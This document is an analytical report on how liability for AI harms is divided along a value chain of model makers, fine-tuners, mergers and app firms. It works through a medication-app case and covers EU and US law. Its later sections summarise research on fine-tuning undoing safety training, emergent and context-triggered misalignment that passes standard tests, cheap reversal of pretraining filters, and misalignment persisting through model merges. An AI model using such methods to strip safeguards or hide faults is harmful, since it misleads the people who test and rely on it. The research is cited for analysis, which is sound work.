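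The firms in an AI value chain hold the records and earlier model versions needed to trace an error. A firm that may have to pay first has a reason to keep them, and to buy from suppliers that can afford their share. The injured person does not have to wait for the firms to finish arguing, and does not lose money if one of them is bankrupt.

The comparison with the hunters is imperfect, because both hunters had been careless. In the medication case, three of the four parties that contributed to the app may have done nothing wrong, and a firm could have to pay for a flaw that somebody else introduced. Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, makes a milder proposal in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, a report commissioned by Mozilla. She would normally make parties share responsibility only if they were at fault, but would ease or reverse the burden of proof and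 give injured people better access to evidence. Stricter liability would apply in some cases. A careful firm would usually owe nothing, but the patient might have to argue about the conduct of four parties at once.

### Manufacturers, components and defects

Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* that EU law has no general liability regime specific to AI. AI instead comes under the same strict liability rules as products such as kettles and cars. The current rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", so neither the old directive nor the new one covered products released on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

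*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer, inside a device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems under the AI Act count as manufacturers. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who is about to release an app built with Anthropic's coding tool, expects these rules to matter more to small software makers than the AI Act. A firm that only uses AI in its own work, such as a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, does not become a manufacturer. The French clinic should not count as one either. The patient can still sue the clinic under French medical law, but that generally requires proof of fault.

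The German firm is a manufacturer because it developed the app. It is also liable for the components it built in, so the patient does not need to know whether the error came from the German code or the Japanese merge. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially can also count as a manufacturer.

The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. This could include the American fine-tuner and the Chinese base model maker, if they released their models commercially. But the app contains a new set of weights calculated from their models, and a court would have to decide whether a model is still a component after somebody has averaged it with another one. If a maker is outside the EU, an importer or representative inside the EU may be liable too.

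A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers factors such as foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. An app that recommends doses to clinics without prompting for kidney function would probably be defective.

An app that asks for the kidney results and gets the dose right 999 times in 1,000 is harder to judge. Nobody is entitled to expect a medical adviser that never errs, so one wrong answer may not prove a defect. Courts could compare the app with a competent doctor or with other apps on the market, and the directive does not specify which. An old model is not defective merely because the firm has released a better one.

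### Disclosure and presumptions

Articles 9 and 10 of the directive make it easier for the patient to prove the defect and its link to the injury.

If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The German firm might have to disclose the app's logs, its test results and its reasons for choosing the merged model. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the firm to present the evidence in a form that an outsider can understand, which matters with AI because the patient could not interpret a file of 70 billion weights.

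The court presumes that the product was defective if the firm does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. An app that recommended a hundred times the usual dose would be an obvious malfunction. But an ordinary dose looks sensible even when the patient has weak kidneys, so that patient would probably have to establish the defect another way.

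Once the patient proves a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if that kind of injury is typical of the defect. If an app ignores kidney function, for example, a typical injury is poisoning by a drug that weak kidneys cannot clear.

Another presumption, which seems well suited to AI, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely, and the court will presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the clinic entered another patient's results.

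These rules work best against the German firm. The disclosure order covers only evidence that a defendant has, and the German firm has no records of how the Chinese and American firms trained their models. To see those records, the patient would have to sue those firms too and make a plausible case that their models were defective. Joint and several liability therefore lets patients choose only among the firms they have a case against.

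The DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, was mainly worried that firms would have to disclose too much. *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), its comments on the German bill, asked legislators to preserve procedural fairness in the disclosure rules. Under the directive, however, a defendant can also ask the court to order the claimant to disclose evidence if it shows why it needs that evidence.

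### Defences, and who still had control

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The Chinese firm could argue that its base model gave correct doses and that later fine-tuning or merging introduced the defect. It could support this by running the original model on the patient's details.

A manufacturer cannot use this defence for defects in software or updates that were still within its control, or for a failure to supply safety updates. A manufacturer that sells access to a model through an API keeps control of it throughout, so it is responsible for errors introduced by even a recent update.

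With open-weight models, control is much less clear. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control over its own modifications and any by others that it "authorises or consents to". Because the MIT licence permits modification, a literal reading would put the American fine-tuning and the Japanese merge within the Chinese firm's control and make it liable for defects they introduced. The firm's ability to publish a corrected version also suggests that it has control.

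EU legislators probably did not intend this result, which would punish firms for choosing a generous licence. The directive's recitals support a narrower reading, under which a manufacturer does not consent to an integration merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. But an express licence is more than a failure to forbid, so a patient's lawyer could still argue that it amounts to consent.

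The rule for components gives the Chinese firm a better defence. A component maker is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product, or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The firm could argue that any competent designer of a medication app would have added a kidney check. DuPont argued similarly when patients sued it over the Teflon in their jaw implants.

A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This "development risk" defence depends on what anyone knew, so a firm cannot rely on its own ignorance. The German firm could have discovered this defect by asking the app about a patient with weak kidneys, even though engineers still cannot list a model's mistakes by reading its weights. The defence would be more plausible for an error that appeared only with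 a rare combination of drugs.

If several firms are liable for the same damage, the patient may claim all of it from any one of them. The clinic's failure to check the dose does not reduce what the German firm owes the patient, though the patient's own carelessness might. No contract or disclaimer can limit the patient's claim, including a notice in the app disclaiming responsibility for medical decisions. However, a clear warning about kidney patients could affect how much safety people were entitled to expect.

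The patient has three years to sue, counted from when the patient knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable firm. The last condition helps patients who have trouble identifying a firm several steps back in the chain. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury took a long time to appear.

### Losses that count

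Only individuals can claim for their losses under the directive, so the clinic could not use it to recover income it lost after the incident became public. An insurer that has paid for the patient's treatment can take over the patient's claim. The German firm may therefore face a large and experienced opponent even if the patient never sues.

| Loss | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Covered |
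| Wages lost and treatment paid for because of the injury | Covered |
| Pain and suffering | Covered where national law allows it |
| Damage to private property | Covered, without the old €500 threshold |
| Damage to property used only for work | Not covered |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Covered |
| The defective app itself | Not covered |
| Money lost without any injury or damage to property or data | Not covered |

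The treatment of lost money matters a great deal for AI. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts it with the seller's strict liability for injuries, and reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. An investor whose agent buys the wrong shares would have to rely on contract or negligence law to recover the loss.

Discrimination does not count as damage under the directive either. A person wrongly rejected by a recruitment program, or charged more for a loan because of a faulty credit score, cannot claim for that loss under these rules. The AI Act treats recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk, so some of the systems with the strictest duties to prevent harm are largely outside the EU's main law on compensation.

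### Twenty-seven national laws

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the Product Liability Directive into effect. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, and seven had taken early steps. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

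Germany has since become at least the fourth. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. As of 4 December, Austria had finished consulting on a ministry draft, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament. Northern Ireland also has to adopt the rules, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, although the rest of the United Kingdom does not.

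France, where the patient lives, had a working group but no published draft when Reed Smith made its count. If France misses the deadline and French law governs the claim, the patient cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. A French court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it could. If that failed, the patient might be able to sue the French state for the loss caused by the delay.

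Member states may make the rules stricter or weaker only where the directive allows it, but their laws will still differ. A comparison by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that keep the development risk defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland does not have the defence, so a company there could be liable for a flaw in a model even if nobody could have discovered the flaw.

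Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption about complex products, though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this. If it does, a Finnish or Swedish patient could find it easier than a French one to win the same case about an app.

The Danish draft would let courts order a defendant to compile existing information into new documents, whereas the Finnish draft would limit their orders to how a firm presents evidence it already has. The Danish draft would also make distributors liable for damage unless they can show they were not at fault. A company that resold the German app in Denmark would therefore face a risk it might not face elsewhere.

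### Dividing a loss of €1,000,000

Suppose that a patient loses €1,000,000 and that the base model maker, the fine-tuner and the app firm are all liable. For simplicity, the example leaves out the Japanese volunteer, who falls under the directive's exclusion for non-commercial free software. Among the three firms, the maker's share is 20 percent, the fine-tuner's 30 percent and the app firm's 50 percent. The patient sues only the app firm, which pays the full amount and then seeks recourse from the other two.

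The app firm is left with the whole loss multiplied by (1 − the total share of the firms that repay it). If only the fine-tuner repays it, the app firm is left with €1,000,000 × (1 − 0.3) = €700,000. This consists of its own share of €500,000 and the €200,000 share of the maker that did not pay.

| Who repays the app firm | Maker bears | Fine-tuner bears | App firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | €200,000 | €300,000 | €500,000 |
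| Fine-tuner only | €0 | €300,000 | €700,000 |
| Maker only | €200,000 | €0 | €800,000 |
| Neither | €0 | €0 | €1,000,000 |

The patient receives €1,000,000 in every row. Only the division among the firms changes.

The European Parliament and Council left that division to national law, and some national laws would soften the result. In Germany, if one debtor's share cannot be recovered, the remaining debtors split it. The fine-tuner and the app firm would then cover the maker's missing €200,000 in the ratio 30 to 50, or €75,000 and €125,000. In total, the fine-tuner would pay €375,000 and the app firm €625,000.

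In the example, the shares are already known. In a real case, the app firm would have to show how much each party contributed to the wrong dose, which the patient could not do. The firm has more money and expertise, but it too may lack the original weights and training records. German law divides the loss equally unless there is a reason to do otherwise, which would mean €333,333 each here. It is also unclear whether the app firm could rely on the directive's presumptions when it sues another company for recourse.

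The app firm therefore bears the risk that the others are insolvent, unreachable or impossible to prove a case against. This is partly fair, because the firm chose the model and the patient did not. It could have paid more for a model from a wealthy supplier with a European office. But if many app firms reasoned this way, they would buy from a few large companies and avoid small fine-tuners and free models, so protecting patients like this would reduce competition.

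If every liable firm is bankrupt or has closed, joint liability gives the patient nothing. The directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money.

### Contracts between the firms

Firms can still agree in advance how to divide a loss among themselves. Under an indemnity, one firm promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits the total one firm can recover from the other.

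The large model makers' standard terms protect customers far better against copyright claims than against claims for physical injury. In their 2025 terms for business customers, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend a customer against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, subject to exceptions. They make no similar promise for injury claims, such as one from a patient who receives the wrong dose. For most other claims, they cap liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI has also required customers to cover claims arising from the applications they build.

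Suppose the German firm had used a model through an API and paid €60,000 a year for it. If a court applied the cap to recourse, the firm could recover only €60,000 of the maker's €200,000 share. After recovering €300,000 from the fine-tuner, it would still bear €640,000. German courts can strike down unfair standard terms even between businesses, so they might not enforce the cap.

There is still a good case for letting the firms divide liability by contract. They know what each precaution costs and who can insure against a failure most cheaply. A fine-tuner could accept liability for medical errors in return for a higher price, while the base model maker covered flaws it already knew about. The contract could also require each firm to keep old versions and give warning of updates. These terms might prevent the injury, and if they did not, they would help the firms work out who caused it.

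Article 25(4) of the AI Act makes part of this compulsory for high-risk systems. The system's provider and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or service must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. Suppliers of free components are exempt, but not if the component is a general-purpose model. Even so, a Chinese laboratory seems unlikely to sign an agreement with every European firm that downloads its weights. The article does not require the parties to agree on who pays for an injury. If the German app counts as a high-risk medical device, this duty too will start only in August 2028.

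Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds software from a micro or small enterprise into its product may agree not to seek recourse from that enterprise if the software proves defective. In EU law, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. If the American fine-tuner were that small and had such an agreement, the German firm would lose the €300,000 and could recover only from the base model maker.

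The waiver protects the fine-tuner less than it appears to, because the patient never agreed to it and could still sue the fine-tuner for the full €1,000,000. The fine-tuner, a company with perhaps a dozen employees, would then have to seek recourse from a much larger one.

According to Covington, the German and Slovak drafts left out the provision. The German government considered it unnecessary because firms can already agree such waivers under ordinary contract law. That is mostly true, since the provision has no effect unless the firms have agreed to a waiver, but an explicit rule would make the waiver harder to challenge in court. Component makers have reason to care about such details because the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents Germany's states, singled them out in January 2026 when it commented on the bill's costs for manufacturers.

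### Where contract stops working

A large bank might negotiate a higher cap or a wider indemnity, but a startup can usually only accept the standard terms or turn to one of the few other suppliers, whose terms may be much the same. The contract therefore reflects which firm needed the other more, and may put the loss on the firm least able to prevent it.

The German firm in the medication case has only the public licence. It is unclear whether the licence's disclaimer stops the firm from seeking recourse, because a court might treat the disclaimer as a valid term between businesses or as too sweeping to enforce. A licence also does not oblige the publisher to keep records, warn of defects or answer an email.

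Even in a chain of paid contracts, each firm usually has a contract only with the firms next to it. An app seller may have an indemnity from its fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner may have one from the base model maker. If the fine-tuner goes bankrupt, the app seller cannot normally use the base model maker's indemnity. An indemnity is also worth no more than the company giving it can pay, which may be only €50,000.

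Insurance can fill some of these gaps. A policy that pays the €700,000 left with the app firm would keep the firm in business, and the insurer might require tests before agreeing to the cover. But insurers have been both extending and restricting cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. An app seller that has been insured for years could find at renewal that its policy no longer covers its main product.

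Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has offered policies on the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs badly. Such a policy may pay only if performance falls below the level the insurer measured at the start. The German app's performance might not have fallen, because it might have given the same wrong answer about kidney patients from its first day.

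*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release for German insurance brokers, warns that the new law may open gaps in existing business policies and urges brokers to review them. Brokers have a commercial interest in such reviews, but the concern is reasonable because many policies date from before software was clearly a product. The Commission must report by December 2030 on how the directive is working, including whether firms can obtain product liability insurance.

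### California's AB 316 and American rules on several wrongdoers

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, addresses a narrower problem. Under it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule covers every firm in the medication case, including the clinic.

AB 316 does not make any of them liable, however. A Californian patient would still have to prove negligence, a product defect or some other ground for a claim. The statute prevents defendants from blaming the machine, but each could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that it did not cause the harm, or that another firm was more at fault. The German firm, for example, could blame the American fine-tuner.

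How much a defendant gains by blaming others depends on the US state. In California, defendants in a negligence case are jointly liable for economic losses such as lost wages and medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Texas makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of responsibility is above 50 percent, with some exceptions. Florida abolished joint liability in most negligence cases in 2006.

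Suppose the €1,000,000 consists of €600,000 in economic losses and €400,000 for pain and suffering, and that only the app firm, with its 50 percent share, can pay.

| Rule | App firm pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive, where national law compensates pain and suffering | €1,000,000 | €0 |
| California, negligence | €600,000 + half of €400,000 = €800,000 | €200,000 |
| Texas | €500,000 | €500,000 |
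| Florida, negligence | €500,000 | €500,000 |

The patient can recover more in California if they can bring a strict liability claim over a single defective product. Courts there then hold each firm in the chain of distribution liable for the whole loss, including pain and suffering, so the patient could claim the same €1,000,000 as under the directive. The patient would first have to persuade the court that the app is a product, as Megan Garcia did at an early stage of the Character.AI case in Florida.

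In Texas and Florida, a jury can assign part of the fault to a party that is not in court. This gives the app firm a strong reason to blame a foreign model maker that will not appear to defend itself. Each percentage point of fault that the jury assigns to the absent maker reduces what the app firm owes by €10,000 and adds that amount to the patient's loss. The firm could save far more in Texas, where it would owe the full €1,000,000 if it were 51 percent at fault but only half if it were 50 percent at fault.

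## Evidence on who can prevent harm and whether its source can be traced

A Texas jury dividing fault into percentages has to judge what each firm could have done about the harm, and an app firm seeking recourse has to show what each supplier contributed to it. Both tasks depend on whether the base model maker's safeguards still work after others have changed the model, and on whether anyone can tell afterwards which stage an error came from. Researchers have run many experiments on these questions since 2025, though mostly with models smaller than those in commercial products.

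### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

After pretraining, makers usually train a model further to refuse dangerous requests and answer with some care. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that later fine-tuning can undo this training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. They think most well-meaning developers do not know this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier research in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely reduced a model's safety. Software that screens training data for toxic text would find nothing to remove from such a set.

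Some medical models have the same weakness, but a fine-tuner can avoid it. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall gain in safety from medical fine-tuning. Three families of medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) became less safe, while another, UltraMedical, consistently improved. The losses probably occurred because training on clinical questions rewards a model for doing what the user asks, which can make it less likely to refuse. The American firm in the medication case could therefore have kept the base model's safeguards, but only by making this a goal and testing for it.

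Some fine-tuning does damage beyond the task it trains. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, puts the rate of such answers at 20 percent for eight selected questions and 6 percent for a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

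Later experiments produced this "emergent misalignment" by training models on bad advice instead of code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models on 168 questions about other subjects. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent for risky financial advice and 27.3 percent for bad sports advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the rate for OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, rose from under 5 percent to over 40 percent after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The two papers used different questions, so their rates are not directly comparable.

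Training on ordinary internet text can have a similar effect to training on bad advice, which no medical software firm would do deliberately. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) built two training sets from an online chemistry forum, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more.

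A firm that checks for the problem may still miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but when the researchers reworded one question to mention a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, a model trained on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary conversation passed the standard test almost perfectly, yet gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when the instructions resembled a coding task. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not reliably remove the fault. The German firm's app could likewise pass ordinary safety tests, then give misaligned answers when a clinic's question resembled something in the American training data.

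The results of these experiments may not carry over to products, because they come from narrowly fine-tuned test models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that such models often contradict themselves when asked the same thing repeatedly, which leading commercial models rarely do. The evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals is firmer, because it comes from the kind of fine-tuning that companies do every day.

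When fine-tuning triggers misbehaviour, part of the cause may already be in the earlier model. Nadaf found a pattern of internal activity in a 14-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one before any harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on bad advice drew on this pattern. When Nadaf blocked it throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. Zhang and colleagues predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in safety scores between questions using only the model's state before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data also mattered.

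A maker and a fine-tuner can therefore both cause the same bad answer. The case against the fine-tuner still seems stronger. But makers have known about emergent misalignment since 2025, and a maker that doesn't warn firms fine-tuning its model about it would struggle to argue that the damage was unforeseeable.

### Knowledge the maker leaves out

A maker can also stop a model from learning something by removing text about it from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and others without the documents a filter had flagged. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the total computing and did not measurably reduce the models' knowledge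 of other subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filter's effect lasted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. They also fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, a test that is at least as important for a value chain. This did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly defeated the safeguards the researchers had added after pretraining.

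A determined person could still reverse the filtering. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing would cost less than $100 for anyone who already had suitable data. Their own experiments used models that predict the properties of proteins, trained without any viral proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost between $47 and $79 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the greater obstacle, since the collection they used, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create.

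Filtering protects fairly well against an honest fine-tuner but poorly against a hostile one with the right data. It is reasonable to expect the maker of a powerful model to take a precaution like this. If somebody then goes to the effort of reversing it, the case for blaming the maker is much weaker.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second layer of protection. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they filtered out medical documents and also trained the model at intervals to do worse on some of them. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical research text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with the size of the model. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data, so someone could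 undo the protection while staying far below the European Commission's one-third threshold for becoming a provider.

None of this would have helped the French patient, because filtering removes knowledge and the app already lacked information about kidneys. A maker that cut medical text to prevent misuse could cause such a fault, which a fine-tuner would then have to repair. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied or a search tool found.

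The maker's most durable safeguard therefore addresses the kind of catastrophe covered by California's SB 53 and the Future of Life Institute's bill. This supports giving makers special duties for those risks, but offers little support for making them the first to answer for everyday mistakes in other firms' products.

### What survives a merge

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) experimented with two open models, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For each model, they merged a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice with one fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both of which had become broadly misaligned. The merged models were 83 to 96 percent as misaligned as the average of their two parents. When they instead merged a misaligned version in equal parts with a harmless one, only about 1 percent of its broad misalignment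 remained.

Merging removed less of the narrow fault than of the broad misalignment. In a merge with 40 percent of a harmless partner, the medical version of Qwen kept 10 percent of its broad misalignment and 37 percent of its tendency to give bad medical answers. Someone who made this merge and ran a general safety test might conclude that it had fixed the problem. To detect the remaining fault, the person in Japan would have had to ask medical questions and recognise a wrong answer. The experiment covered only merges of LoRA additions, so its figures may not hold for a merge of whole models like the Japanese one.

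Merging can also weaken safeguards. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging each of two instruction-trained models with the base model it came from. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level, while knowledge of hazardous subjects barely changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public. This is a fair point about deliberate misuse, but a customer who buys a product built on the merge may expect it to behave as carefully as the instruction-trained model.

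It is less clear how often merging creates a danger that neither parent had. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this can happen and that nobody can test a merged model on every possible input. Zhou and Rodolà tested one unusual skill, extracting a secret word from another model's internal activity, and none of their merges matched a model trained on both parents' tasks together. Because they tested only one skill, their result does not rule out the danger the survey describes.

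### Where prevention costs least

The earlier comparison between one round of retraining and hundreds of separate tests depended on the maker's fix reaching every product. The experiments on fine-tuning and merging give good reason not to assume that it would.

Suppose 1,000 app firms build on one base model and each faces an expected loss of €1,000. The maker can halve every firm's loss for €200,000 in total. Each app firm can halve its own loss for €300. If the maker and all the app firms act, a quarter of the original loss remains. The last column shows what happens if later tuning cancels the maker's safeguard in 60 percent of the apps.

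| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Total cost if the safeguard survives everywhere | Total cost if it fails in 60% of apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Maker only | €200,000 | €700,000 | €1,000,000 |
| App firms only | €300,000 | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| Maker and all app firms | €500,000 | €750,000 | €900,000 |

If the safeguard survives, the maker should act alone, because adding the app firms' precautions would cost another €300,000 and prevent only €250,000 of losses. If the safeguard fails in 600 apps, those apps still lose €600,000 and the other 400 lose €200,000. Including the €200,000 the maker spent, the total is the same as if nobody had acted. In that case, it is cheapest for the app firms to act alone.

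If only the maker acts, the cost is €700,000 + €500,000 × f, where f is the share of apps in which the safeguard fails. This equals the app firms' cost of €800,000 when f is 20 percent. Above that fairly low failure rate, the app firms become the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, in Calabresi's sense. None of the experiments measured the failure rate across commercial apps.

A mixed arrangement can do better if the maker acts and an app firm takes its own precaution only when the safeguard has failed in its version. The total is then €700,000 + €300,000 × f. At a failure rate of 10 percent, that is €730,000, compared with €750,000 for the maker alone. The mixed arrangement is also better than leaving everything to the app firms as long as f is below a third. However, each app firm must find out whether the safeguard still works, and the example leaves out the cost of doing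 so. A law could keep that cost down by requiring the maker to publish a test with each safeguard and requiring anyone who changes the model to run the test again.

### Rules that target one stage

The example treats each firm's efforts as fixed, but a firm may do less once the law makes another firm do more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical game between a model maker and a firm that adapts the model. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms agree how to split the revenue, the maker chooses how safe to make the model, and the adapting firm chooses how much safety to add. Safer products earn more, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

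In the simplest version, with all costs and prices set to 1 and revenue split equally, the profits are:

maker's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety of the base model)²

app firm's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety added by the app firm)²

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 of safety, the point where a little more would cost as much as it earned, so the product's safety level is 0.50. If the regulator requires the app firm to reach 0.40, the maker can spend nothing on safety and still be sure that the app firm will reach that level alone.

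| Rule | Base model's safety | Final safety | Maker's profit | App firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Final product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| Base model must reach 0.50 and final product 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The weak rule makes the product a fifth less safe, and the app firm loses most of its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. A requirement cannot reduce safety if it is set at or above the safety level reached without regulation, here 0.50.

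The last row shows that requirements on both firms can make the product safer and both firms richer. A binding rule lets each firm rely on the other to do its share. A promise would not be enough, because once the maker has done its share, the app firm earns more by stopping early.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer uses the analogy of a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. Laufer adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability would work better than audits or taxes.

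The maker in this game shares in the revenue, as does a company that sells access through an API. Such a company might well cut back if the law placed all the duties on its customers. A company like Alibaba, which gives Qwen away, has no such income to protect, with or without a rule. The game is therefore a stronger argument for duties on firms that sell their models than on firms that give them away.

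Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study which policies leave consumers better off once they have paid for an AI product. Their game has one model maker, which charges for fine-tuning and for use, and two competing app firms. It too shows how a rule for one stage changes behaviour at another, though it does not cover safety or liability. Policies that lower the price of apps also reduce what the app firms can earn from fine-tuning, so they may do less of it and sell worse products. Such policies help consumers only when computing or preparing the data is expensive, while subsidies for computing help only when these costs are low.

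In this economic model, policies that make app firms compete on quality always help consumers. They also raise the profits of the AI model's maker and lower the app firms' profits. If publishing medical apps' error rates had the same effect, patients and model makers would gain and app firms would lose profits, which may explain why app firms would be slow to publish them voluntarily.

### Running the test again at each stage

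Hacker and Holweg propose comparing an original model with its modified version. The German firm could extend this comparison to every stage of the medication case. Suppose it invents 1,000 patients with weak kidneys and counts how many wrong doses each version recommends. Each row of the table shows one possible set of results.

| Base model | American version | Other parent | Merge | Merge inside the app | Most likely source |
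|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 310 | 20 | 160 | 165 | Pretraining |
| 20 | 300 | 20 | 160 | 165 | American fine-tuning |
| 20 | 20 | 300 | 160 | 165 | The other parent |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 300 | 305 | The merging itself |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 300 | The way the German firm built the app |

These counts show how often each version errs, but a court has to decide about a single injury. It could reason as courts sometimes do about exposure to toxic chemicals. In the second row, the merge makes 160 errors and the base model makes 20. If the 160 include all 20 of the base model's errors, the later changes account for the other 140, or 87.5 percent, which easily meets a more-likely-than-not standard. If the merge had made only 30 errors, the later changes would account for a third of them, and a claim against the American firm would probably fail.

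The patient may not need any of this, because of the product liability directive's presumptions about causation, but the German firm would probably need it when seeking recourse.

Small samples can mislead. A model that gives 6 wrong answers out of 100 may be no worse than one that gives 3, but a difference between 600 and 300 wrong answers out of 10,000 would be hard to explain by chance. An expert also has to test the actual weights, not a reconstruction. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to their fine-tuning setup led to surprisingly different safety results, so someone who repeated the American firm's training from its notes could produce a safer or more dangerous model than the one that reached the patient.

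The wording of the questions matters just as much. Dubiński and colleagues showed with fishing trips that a fault may appear only in a particular context. The fairest test would use the app's own instructions and the record the clinic entered, which is possible only if the German firm kept both.

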